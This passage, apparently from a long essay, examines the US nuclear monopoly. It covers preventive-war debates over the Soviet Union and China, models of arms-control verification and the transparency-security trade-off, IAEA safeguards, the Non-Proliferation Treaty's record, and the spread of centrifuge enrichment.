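| General Albert Wedemeyer, director of army plans | January 1947 | A Soviet bomb within a few years |
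| Central Intelligence Agency | July 1948 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Groves's forecast depended heavily on his belief that the Soviets lacked good uranium. He did not share this reasoning because he considered the ore purchases a state secret, so nobody could point out its weaknesses. People gave his opinion extra weight because they assumed he knew things they did not. When others disagreed, he could say they lacked the facts.

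He also badly underestimated Soviet industry. In a 1948 magazine article he likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. By contrast, about 60 percent of Americans surveyed in October 1947 wrongly thought that the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity.

A correct forecast might have changed what the United States did before the first Soviet test, though it would not have stopped the Soviet programme. Many policymakers were so sure of the American lead that they opposed even a system for detecting Soviet tests. They also had little reason to think hard about using force, since a danger ten years away did not seem to justify an immediate war.

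### The case for preventive war

Some people, including Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, wanted a war, or at least the threat of one. The political writer James Burnham, in *The Struggle for the World* (1947), called for subversion to bring down the Soviet state and, if that failed, air strikes on military targets. The military analyst George Eliot proposed in 1949 that Washington give Moscow a choice between accepting the Baruch Plan and having its atomic plants bombed.

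The philosopher Bertrand Russell is the most surprising name on the list, and people still argue about what he meant. He clearly wanted the United States to threaten war to force the Soviet Union into an international agreement. One listener remembered him saying that America should attack before the Soviets had the bomb. That memory is weak evidence that Russell wanted an attack, and someone who makes such a threat may hope never to carry it out. But a threat works only if the other side believes it, so his position was closer to Burnham's than his admirers might accept. Russell denied for years that he had held such views, then admitted that he had.

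As that listener recalled the speech, Russell reasoned that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, that the two powers would eventually fight, and that a war between two nuclear powers would be far worse than one fought immediately. The conclusion follows if war was inevitable, but much of the case rests on that premise, and more than seventy-five years later the war has not happened. Nobody in 1948 could have known that, and the world may have avoided war by luck.

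Air force officers had a more technical argument. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, traces it to the older theory that no defence can stop all the bombers in a large attack, so a country has to destroy them before they take off. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that an enemy committed an act of war just by building a force intended to destroy the United States. Destroying that force first would then count as self-defence, and the same reasoning would apply to almost any rival that armed itself.

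The idea of striking first reached the White House. A board evaluating the American atomic tests at Bikini concluded in 1947 that the country should revise its notion of aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Truman the report with those paragraphs bracketed for his careful consideration, and said that the decision was political. Truman never adopted the policy, and later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." The air force removed Anderson in 1950 after he recommended preventive war in an interview.

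### Why the United States did not attack

Truman objected partly on moral grounds, but the military prospects were also poor. A January 1946 plan called for dropping 98 atomic bombs on 17 Soviet cities and holding another 98 in reserve. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them. Soviet atomic plants were widely scattered, and American planners knew so little about the country that they struggled to choose targets of any kind.

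A strike on the plants would probably have started a general war. The Soviet army had shrunk to 175 divisions, but the Western allies had fewer than 800,000 soldiers in continental Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe think Soviet forces would have occupied much of Europe for at least a year, and that millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands of people in allied countries would have died. They admit these figures are crude.

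Bombing cities might not have won the war either. In 1949 the Joint Chiefs received the Harmon Report, a study of an atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will to fight, and might unite people behind their government. So the monopoly, with the arsenal of the time, did not give the United States a usable way to disarm its rival.

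American voters were tired of war and wanted the troops home. Support for preventive war did not grow much until after 1950, when the Soviets already had the bomb. By June 1950 the United States had almost 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them to the Soviet Union. It was therefore much better able to attack in the year after the monopoly ended than in 1946 or 1947. By then the Soviet Union could hit back with atomic bombs, but only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling weapons into harbours.

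In 1947 James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, called the years before any rival could attack with weapons of mass destruction "our years of opportunity". The historian Marc Trachtenberg describes similar thinking between 1949 and 1954 in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89), whose title refers to something that loses value over time whether or not its owner uses it. Officials in those years worried that growing Soviet forces would cancel out American nuclear superiority. Trachtenberg argues that this worry affected policy at the highest levels and that interest in preventive war extended beyond a few generals.

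A country that is losing an advantage can also try to slow the loss, and the US government mostly did that. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, the State Department official Paul Nitze led the team that wrote NSC-68, a secret review of national strategy, in early 1950. The team rejected preventive war and recommended a large military build-up.

The idea of preventive war came up again after the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen device in August 1953. In September, President Dwight Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum to his Secretary of State whether an endless arms race might oblige the United States to start a war at the best moment. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman briefly considered a preventive strike after the test, but they almost certainly mean Eisenhower, because Truman had left office in January. Eisenhower's government formally ruled out preventive war in 1954.

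### The debate over China, 1960–1964

By 1960 the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all tested bombs, and China was working on one. American officials nevertheless planned for preventive force more concretely than they had in the 1940s, which suggests that the spread of the bomb had not ended that option. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents.

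President Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, remembered him musing about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese plants. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs gave the Pentagon a list of ways to pressure China, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air attacks and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. LeMay, by then acting chairman, signed the covering memorandum, which called overt force "unrealistic" and warned that China might retaliate and the conflict escalate. It added that the Chinese might give way quickly, though, if the Soviet Union joined in or at least approved.

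So Kennedy sought Moscow's help in stopping China from getting the bomb. In May the Soviet ambassador refused to discuss the subject. In July Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman raised it with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who replied that having the bomb would make China "more restrained". Khrushchev had quarrelled bitterly with Mao Zedong, but he could hardly help the Americans attack another communist country.

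The administration went on without him and discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, who offered troops if the United States provided transport. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach a plant as far inland as Baotou without being shot down. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack, but it required so many sorties that the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

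Spy planes and satellites gave the United States better intelligence than it had in Stalin's time, but its analysts still misunderstood China's nuclear programme. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and mistook the plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They also thought the uranium separation plant at Lanzhou was too small to make weapons material, when it was months away from doing so. A raid planned around plutonium could have left Lanzhou standing. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October 1964, surprising American intelligence.

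By then the case for attacking had weakened. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. He thought the Chinese mainly wanted to deter an attack on their territory. Lyndon Johnson, who had succeeded Kennedy as president, was running for election and did not want a confrontation.

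An attack was still possible after a second nuclear power emerged, but it was more complicated because Washington now wanted Moscow's help or at least its consent. The other obstacles were much the same as during the monopoly in the 1940s. Planners did not know enough about the targets, and they feared that a limited strike would lead to a larger war.

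## When can a leader trade its lead for a verified agreement?

A leader that cannot stop its rivals by force can still try to trade its lead for their restraint. Both sides would save the cost of an arms race and reduce the risk of war. But each has to rely on the other to keep the agreement later, when the other may benefit from breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

A leader can sign a treaty to hand over its weapons in five years, but it will still be the stronger party then and may find a reason to keep them. The Baruch Plan's order of stages exposed the Soviet Union to this risk. The laggard can promise not to build the weapon, but it may go on working in secret, and once it succeeds the leader can no longer punish it at low risk.

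*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to arms control because inspection creates a new commitment problem. The inspecting state cannot promise not to exploit what it learns. This complicates inspection as a remedy, even for the laggard's half of the problem.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

In the model, two states bargain over something they both want, such as territory or influence. One of them might arm, and the other watches. Coe and Vaynman do not assume that the watching state has a monopoly, but its position is close enough to a leader's, and the other state's to a laggard's, to use those names. Each round has four steps:

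1. The leader offers the laggard a share, or it takes a costly action such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. A costly action ends the bargaining.
2. The laggard decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If the laggard accepts, it decides whether to spend *k* on arming. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then knows that the laggard is armed.
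4. If the attempt fails, the leader still detects it with probability τ. Spies and satellites provide some chance of detection, and inspectors raise it.

Without a deal, the laggard tries to arm, because the leader would have to make better offers to an armed rival. It also keeps inspectors out, which stops the leader from learning things that would help in a war but does not hide the programme, since both sides already know about it. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that a state has a forbidden weapon.

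The leader can tolerate the laggard's programme or act against it. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe studied this choice in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), assuming that states cannot observe each other's arming perfectly. In Coe and Vaynman's version, the leader compares what it expects from conflict with what peace would leave it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace is worth 100 to the two sides together and that the laggard's arming will use up 10. If the laggard can expect 50 from arming in peace, the leader is left with 40. The leader will then attack if it expects more than 40 from attacking now, and wait if it expects less.

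This fits the American decision not to attack in the 1940s, when the United States could expect little from a war. However, the model treats an attack and an arms build-up as the same kind of move. That helps explain why arms control fails, but the model cannot be used to predict which of the two a leader will choose.

The alternative is a deal in which the laggard refrains from arming and the leader makes it better offers. If either is caught cheating, both go back to behaving as they would without a deal. The laggard will therefore resume arming if the leader stops making good offers. A laggard that could no longer arm would have little leverage over the leader.

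Some deals need no inspectors, because the leader can see enough from outside. In simplified notation, such a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two sides together save by having a deal, and *G* is how much better off the laggard would be with the new weapon than if the leader caught and punished it. The factor δ, which is less than one, discounts the future. The left-hand side is the reward the laggard risks losing by cheating, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds or because the leader detects a failed attempt. The right-hand side is what the laggard can expect to gain by cheating.

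So a laggard needs closer monitoring if it can arm quickly or would gain a lot by arming. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because cheating on the limit changes the balance of power less.

If spies and satellites are not enough, the laggard can admit inspectors. If the inspectors learned only whether it was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation to cheat. This holds even for a rival that could build a decisive weapon quickly, though people often assume such a rival is too dangerous to make a deal with. With perfect inspection, the leader would notice any arming at once and could respond just as it would have without the deal, so it would be no worse off for having tried one.

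Real inspectors may also learn how to attack a base or how poorly its troops are equipped. An agreement therefore needs inspection thorough enough to deter the laggard from cheating, but not so revealing that the leader would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, there is no deal. This is the transparency-security trade-off. In the version of the model where both states can arm, a severe trade-off on either side prevents agreement.

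### An example with numbers

Suppose a laggard would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *p*, its average gain from cheating is 30(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 30 − 50*p*. This falls to zero at *p* = 0.6, so inspection deters cheating only if it catches at least 60 percent of attempts.

Now suppose the agreement saves the laggard 10 by sparing it an arms race. If inspections that reach 60 percent also expose it to a loss of 12, it is better off refusing. If they expose it to a loss of only 6, it gains 4 and can sign. More or less intrusive inspections don't rescue the first case, as a few more invented figures show:

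| Chance of detection | Average gain from cheating | Loss from exposure, many secrets near the inspected sites | Loss from exposure, few secrets near the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 60% | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 80% | −10 | 16 | 8 |

The 60 and 80 percent inspections both work when few secrets are nearby, but when there are many, the laggard can tolerate only the 40 percent inspection, which leaves cheating profitable.

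A monopoly may raise the laggard's loss from 6 towards 12, because a map of the laggard's plants is more useful to a leader that can bomb them without fear of nuclear retaliation. This is an inference from the model, not something Coe and Vaynman show. A monopoly may also raise how much inspection is required, because a first bomb changes a country's position more than a hundredth bomb does. If the gain from undetected cheating were 60 instead of 30, inspectors would have to catch 75 percent of attempts.

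The effect may not always be large. A state with nuclear weapons has to hide some of them so that they survive an attack, which gives it a new secret to protect. The Soviet Union also kept resisting inspectors after 1949, which suggests that the monopoly was not the only obstacle.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test their model on three arms races. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended, but American spies could not confirm the suspension. They had missed much of the nuclear programme before the war, and the remaining secrets came out largely because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

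Only intrusive inspections could have settled whether Iraq was hiding weapons work, but the United States was also helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact plotters. Saddam lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

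Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that the war would not have happened without the trade-off goes further than their evidence supports. They assume that Washington acted largely to end the weapons programmes, but a government already backing coups might not have tolerated Saddam even if inspectors had found nothing. Their evidence on why Iraq obstructed the inspectors is much better.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to agree on armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors because spies and newspapers could keep track of the ships. The treaties held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led those countries to abandon them. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made commercial planes could soon make bombers.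 France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen that its stocks of war material were dangerously low.

Britain had promised under the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against Germany, and it worried that the French might stop believing the promise if inspections showed them how weak Britain was. American leaders had a similar reason for hiding their tiny stock of atomic bombs in 1946. Inspection of land and air forces was feasible, since the Allies had carried it out in Germany after the First World War, but Germany had lost that war and could not refuse.

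The superpowers understood the trade-off early on. In 1951 the CIA studied what a mutual count of weapons would reveal and which side would learn more. It expected the Soviets to gain heavily from inspections of atomic research, and the Americans to gain more general information about a closed country. Coe and Vaynman also found that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted at home, confident that Moscow would refuse.

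In 1964 the two governments discussed a freeze on bombers and missiles. The Soviet Union rejected inspections, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. Spy satellites later made a similar agreement possible. SALT I, signed in 1972, limited missile silos and submarines, which satellites could count, and left out the missiles themselves. (Coe and Vaynman's appendix dates it to 1979, the year of its successor, SALT II.)

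Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, because the missiles it banned could be moved on launchers at night. The United States first asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", but its officials then realised that the Soviets would have the same right to inspect American sites. The hardest case was a Soviet plant that made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, whose first stages were identical. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the missile's closed canister. Inspectors could then identify which missile was leaving while learning very little else.

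The scanner is the most encouraging detail in the three histories because it shows that better technology can reduce the trade-off. But none of the three involved a state trading away a monopoly. The conflict between Iraq and the United States was the most unequal. The trade-off was severe in that case, though the American attempts to overthrow Saddam may alone explain why.

Coe and Vaynman note that these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That share shows the cases were important, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

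### When politics changes

The 1987 treaty also depended on Soviet leaders changing their minds about inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev and his colleagues decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and disorganisation. The chief of the general staff warned that inspectors would see how weak the Soviet divisions in Europe were, and the politicians overruled him.

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that domestic upheaval, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible because it makes a rival's behaviour less certain. States that used to rely on an informal understanding may want a written agreement with light monitoring as a hedge. States that expected their rival to cheat may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The 1987 treaty looks like an example of this second case.

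If Vaynman is right, the best moment for an agreement depends partly on events whose timing a leader cannot control. Stalin ruled the Soviet Union throughout the American nuclear monopoly and died in 1953, after it had ended. Even an American president who cared a great deal about international control could not have both waited for a new Soviet government and kept the monopoly.

### Which technologies are easiest to limit

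How much inspectors have to see also depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study 24 military technologies and sort them by two variables. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Distinguishability also depends on how a technology is made, where it is deployed and how quickly someone could convert it to military use.

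The other variable is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Long-range rockets are mainly used to carry warheads and launch satellites, while ships have many uses. Wide use makes inspection more dangerous for the inspected state, because an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships may also see everything else under construction there.

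| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreement possible with spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with intensive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the bottom right a "dead zone". Inspections intrusive enough to catch cheating there would reveal too much. This pattern helps explain why states accept inspectors in nuclear plants but not in software companies, although Vaynman and Volpe recognize that politics also affects the outcome.

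A treaty can make a technology easier to monitor by banning some civilian uses along with the military ones. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan did this by making every uranium mine outside the international authority a violation. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicle production, which would have made a mechanised army easy to spot. Nobody would have accepted that, because people and businesses needed cars and lorries.

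Entrenchment, the dependence that Collingridge described, makes such a ban more disruptive. If Vaynman and Volpe are right about integration, it should also make inspection riskier, since each new use exposes more secrets to inspectors.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader can offer to share technology as well as to disarm. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use peaceful nuclear technology and inspects their plants. The model covers technologies that benefit the country deploying them but spread the risks widely.

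A leader's promise to pay the laggard not to race may not be credible, because the leader moves further ahead while the laggard holds back. Eventually the laggard would have so little chance of catching up that the leader could stop paying. Sharing discoveries instead generally helps the laggard keep up, so it can still threaten to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. Stafford and Trager find that this can sustain the agreement without an outside enforcer or perfect monitoring by either side.

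When the winner of a race stands to gain a lot, the two sides can avoid racing only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. This may be because a leader far ahead has little to fear from the laggard and so little reason to share, while a laggard close behind has a good chance of winning and so little reason to stop.

So a leader's chance of making this kind of deal may be poor at the start of a monopoly, improve as the laggard catches up, and then disappear. The leader also has to judge the gap correctly, because a government that believed a forecast as wrong as General Groves's could miss the period when a pact would work.

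Sharing discoveries may help the laggard build the forbidden technology. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) mentions critics of the nuclear arrangements who think peaceful assistance led some countries to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built. A pact of this kind requires discoveries that are valuable to the laggard but of little use for the technology it has given up. Such discoveries may be hard to find for general-purpose technologies.

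Trager suggests a less demanding bargain for autonomous weapons. A few powerful states would be allowed to develop the weapons, and they would keep other states from getting them and protect those that went without. He thinks that powerful states rarely accept arms control that limits their own power, and that it is much harder to remove a capability once many states have it than to keep them from getting it, which supports acting early. His bargain largely avoids the leader's half of the commitment problem, since the leader keeps its weapons. But the laggards still have to believe its promise of protection and accept a permanent disadvantage.

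### How much delay a leader can afford

A leader can accept imperfect inspections if it would still have time to respond after discovering a breach. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines this problem for AI companies that agree to slow down. Suppose two companies agree to work at half speed and one secretly returns to full speed. If its rival notices after six months, the cheat has gained three months of full-speed work. In general, the gain is *L*(1 − *g*), where *L* is the delay before detection and *g* is the agreed speed as a fraction of full speed. The rival can then speed up too, but the cheat keeps that gain.

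*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that companies cannot sustain a slowdown if the risk of disaster is low enough and detecting a violation takes any time. If the risk is high enough, they can sustain one however late violations are detected, because no company wants to set off a race. Even then, an all-out race remains possible, since a company that expects its rival to race has reason to race too.

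That model concerns rivals who are pacing each other, but its reasoning about delay also applies to a leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) defines "catch-up time" as the number of months a leader could stop work completely and still be ahead. This can differ from the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now), because a follower that can learn from the leader's results may cover the same ground faster. If a leader has nine months of catch-up time and inspectors need six months to notice that the follower has broken an agreement to stop, the leader can still restart before it loses its position. With only three months, it could not restart in time, so it would need much faster inspections to sign safely.

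A leader that is far ahead can settle for slower and less intrusive inspections, which are also the kind a weak laggard is most likely to accept. This advantage of a long lead partly offsets the monopoly's effect on the trade-off.

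## Why did the main nuclear controls come after the monopoly had ended?

When the American monopoly ended in August 1949, there were almost no international controls on nuclear technology. Governments created the main ones over the next three decades, as more countries got the bomb. If control becomes impossible once a technology spreads, these controls should have achieved very little.

| Control | Began | Countries that had tested a bomb by then | What it does |
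|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1957 | 3 | Promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects its use |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 5 | Bars all other members from getting the bomb |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 6 | Sets common conditions for nuclear exports |

### What the controls require

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. Its system of accounting and inspection, called safeguards, at first covered only the plants and materials that a government or supplier had chosen to put under it, so a country could run an inspected reactor beside an uninspected one.

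The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed that gap for its members. It opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help anyone else get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and the treaty confirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology. A member can leave on three months' notice.

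India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in May 1974 it tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London and began to agree on common rules, so that a buyer could not get easier terms by changing supplier. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members sell listed goods only if the buyer accepts safeguards. Since 1992 they have generally required safeguards on all of the buyer's nuclear material and facilities. The rules are not legally binding, and in 2008 the members exempted India from the 1992 requirement.

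These controls are weaker than the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which called for international ownership and eventual American disarmament. The IAEA only inspects plants that others own, and the treaty sets no date by which the five recognised powers must disarm. People who see the monopoly as a unique chance to adopt the better scheme are assuming that it was available, which Stalin's attitude makes doubtful.

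### How safeguards work

Governments declare their nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, take samples, seal containers and install cameras that run between visits. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) puts the agency's target at about a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion that large.

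Bookkeeping alone can't reliably detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium from a big plant. Suppose a plant separates 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within one percent. Its books could be wrong by 8 kilograms, enough for a bomb, without anybody cheating. Seals and cameras help because they can show that someone moved material even when the measurements are too rough to reveal it.

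A government can also cheat at a site it has never declared. Iraq was a party to the treaty, but it ran a large secret programme that inspectors mostly missed until 1991. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that consent to it. Allison and Herzog observe that detection usually improves in sudden steps after a crisis. The suppliers likewise organised themselves to control exports only after India's test.

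The control system focuses on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium because the final assembly of a bomb can be done in a small laboratory. Production needs larger plants, some of which release traces that investigators can detect. The system therefore depends heavily on production remaining hard to hide.

### Two rivals with a shared interest

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty worked because the two superpowers enforced it together. Both wanted to keep other countries, including their own allies, from getting nuclear weapons.

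The United States and the Soviet Union had both learned from experience that an ally with its own bomb was harder to lead. The Soviet Union helped China's bomb programme until 1959, but the two countries were bitter rivals by the time China tested a bomb in 1964. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966.

If the United States had pressed West Germany not to acquire nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union let its own allies do as they chose, the Americans would have carried the whole burden of stopping the spread, and the Soviets could have exploited the quarrel. The superpowers avoided both problems by colluding. But coercing every country would have been too much even for the two of them, so they needed most countries to comply willingly in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament.

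Coercion and consent supported each other. A country gives up less by renouncing the bomb if it expects the superpowers to stop its neighbours from getting one, and when most countries comply willingly, there are few left to coerce. Coe and Vaynman found evidence that the superpowers colluded, both in the treaty negotiations and in data on how they reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules. In August 1967, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty. Ten years later the Soviets warned Washington about an apparent test site in the Kalahari Desert, several governments put pressure on South Africa, and it did not test.

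The timing of the main nuclear controls is a problem for the claim that the monopoly was the best time to act. Until 1949 the Soviet Union was the country without the bomb that most wanted it, and it had no reason to help stop others from getting the bomb. It could want to stop them only once it had its own, so the weapon's spread to a second country created a partner in enforcement that a sole holder could not have had. The change was slow, though, and Khrushchev was still refusing to help stop China in 1963.

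Historians disagree about how much collusion explains. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, responding in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), thinks Coe and Vaynman pay too little attention to the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a West German bomb and to strategic parity, when the superpowers were equally exposed to each other's weapons and both wanted to stabilise Europe. If he is right, the United States had to lose its superiority as well as its monopoly before the two could cooperate fully. That would make the early years of the bomb an even worse time for this kind of control.

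### Stopping allies as well as enemies

The historian Francis Gavin emphasizes more what the United States did by itself. He argues that stopping the spread of the bomb was a main aim of American strategy throughout the Cold War, alongside containing communism and promoting liberal capitalism. The methods, which he calls "strategies of inhibition", included treaties, sanctions and threats. They also included alliances, because a country under American protection had less need for its own bomb. Gavin thinks this also helps explain why the United States kept seeking nuclear superiority when both sides could already destroy each other, since greater strength made its promises to protect allies more convincing.

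The United States put much of the pressure on its allies. In the 1970s it pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence, to stop work that could have led to nuclear weapons. Hal Brands, another reviewer in the forum, asks how much of the restraint in countries such as West Germany and South Korea came from the promise of protection and how much from the American troops stationed there. The answer affects how far others could copy the policy, because promising protection costs much less than stationing troops abroad.

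The United States did not always put stopping the spread of nuclear weapons first. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it needed Pakistan's help, and Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich thinks accounts like Gavin's sometimes make American policy look more consistent than it was.

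When the United States failed to stop a country from building nuclear weapons, it could still try to limit what the country did with them. Nicholas Miller and Or Rabinowitz studied American dealings with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, which all built nuclear weapons despite American objections. The United States then pressed them to keep the weapons hidden and not to test or use them. Brands thinks this had some success. South Africa did not reveal its bombs until it had dismantled them, and Israel has still not officially acknowledged having any.

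### Nine countries instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with "15 or 20 or 25 nations" that had nuclear weapons. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea in addition to the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The United States and Russia hold about 90 percent of the warheads.

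The comparison is striking, but the treaty may deserve only part of the credit for the difference. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to describe a frightening future. Forecasts of this kind also tend to count the countries that could build a bomb, including many that never wanted one. About thirty countries have looked into building one, and most gave up the idea for reasons that included cost, domestic politics and American protection.

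Countries choose whether to join the treaty, so comparing members with non-members doesn't show whether it works. In an invented world of 100 countries, 20 want a bomb and 80 don't. All 80 join the treaty, and so do 10 of the 20. Among the countries that want a bomb, half of the members and half of the non-members start a programme. That is 5 of the 90 members, or about 6 percent, and 5 of the 10 non-members, or 50 percent, so the treaty looks very effective even though it made no difference.

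Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed this selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They adjusted statistically for how inclined each government was to join the treaty, and still found that countries that had ratified it were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than the raw comparison, but nobody can observe what a government would have done without the treaty. If the adjustment poorly reflects what governments wanted, some of the selection problem remains.

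The comparison can also understate the treaty's effect. If the treaty reassures a country that its neighbours won't build a bomb, it may restrain that country even before it joins, which would narrow the difference between members and non-members. Coe and Vaynman think the treaty and its enforcement together reduced proliferation substantially, contrary to what most earlier studies had found. The statistics make it hard to believe that the treaty did nothing, but they can't show how many of the nuclear powers Kennedy warned about would have emerged without it.

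### Does control need only a few holders?

The record might still support the narrower claim, in favor of acting early, that control depends on having few holders, even if not just one. In 1968 only five countries had tested a bomb, and making the material for one still usually took a large industrial effort. The gas centrifuge is a good test of this claim because it made uranium enrichment much easier to copy and hide.

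A centrifuge is a tall, thin cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, move towards the wall, and the gas nearer the middle becomes a little richer in uranium-235. Operators pass this richer gas to another centrifuge and repeat the process.

The wartime plants at Oak Ridge had relied heavily on gaseous diffusion, which pushes the gas through a porous barrier. Lighter molecules pass through slightly faster, so each barrier can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most 1.0043. Enriching natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235 requires raising that ratio by a factor of about 1,257. The minimum number of steps, *n*, therefore satisfies 1.0043ⁿ = 1,257, which gives roughly 1,700 steps. If a simple centrifuge achieves a factor of 1.3, the same calculation gives about 27 steps.

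Real plants need more steps than this, and a centrifuge plant needs many machines working in parallel because each handles very little gas. But it uses a small fraction of the electricity and fits into an ordinary industrial building. Centrifuges therefore made it much riskier to assume, as Barnard and colleagues had, that a secret bomb programme would be too conspicuous to hide.

Secrecy came too late to contain the main ideas behind the centrifuge for enriching uranium. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe helped develop a simple, effective version as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, and after his release he rebuilt it at the University of Virginia. He described it in a public report in 1960. The American government then made further work secret and asked its allies to do the same.

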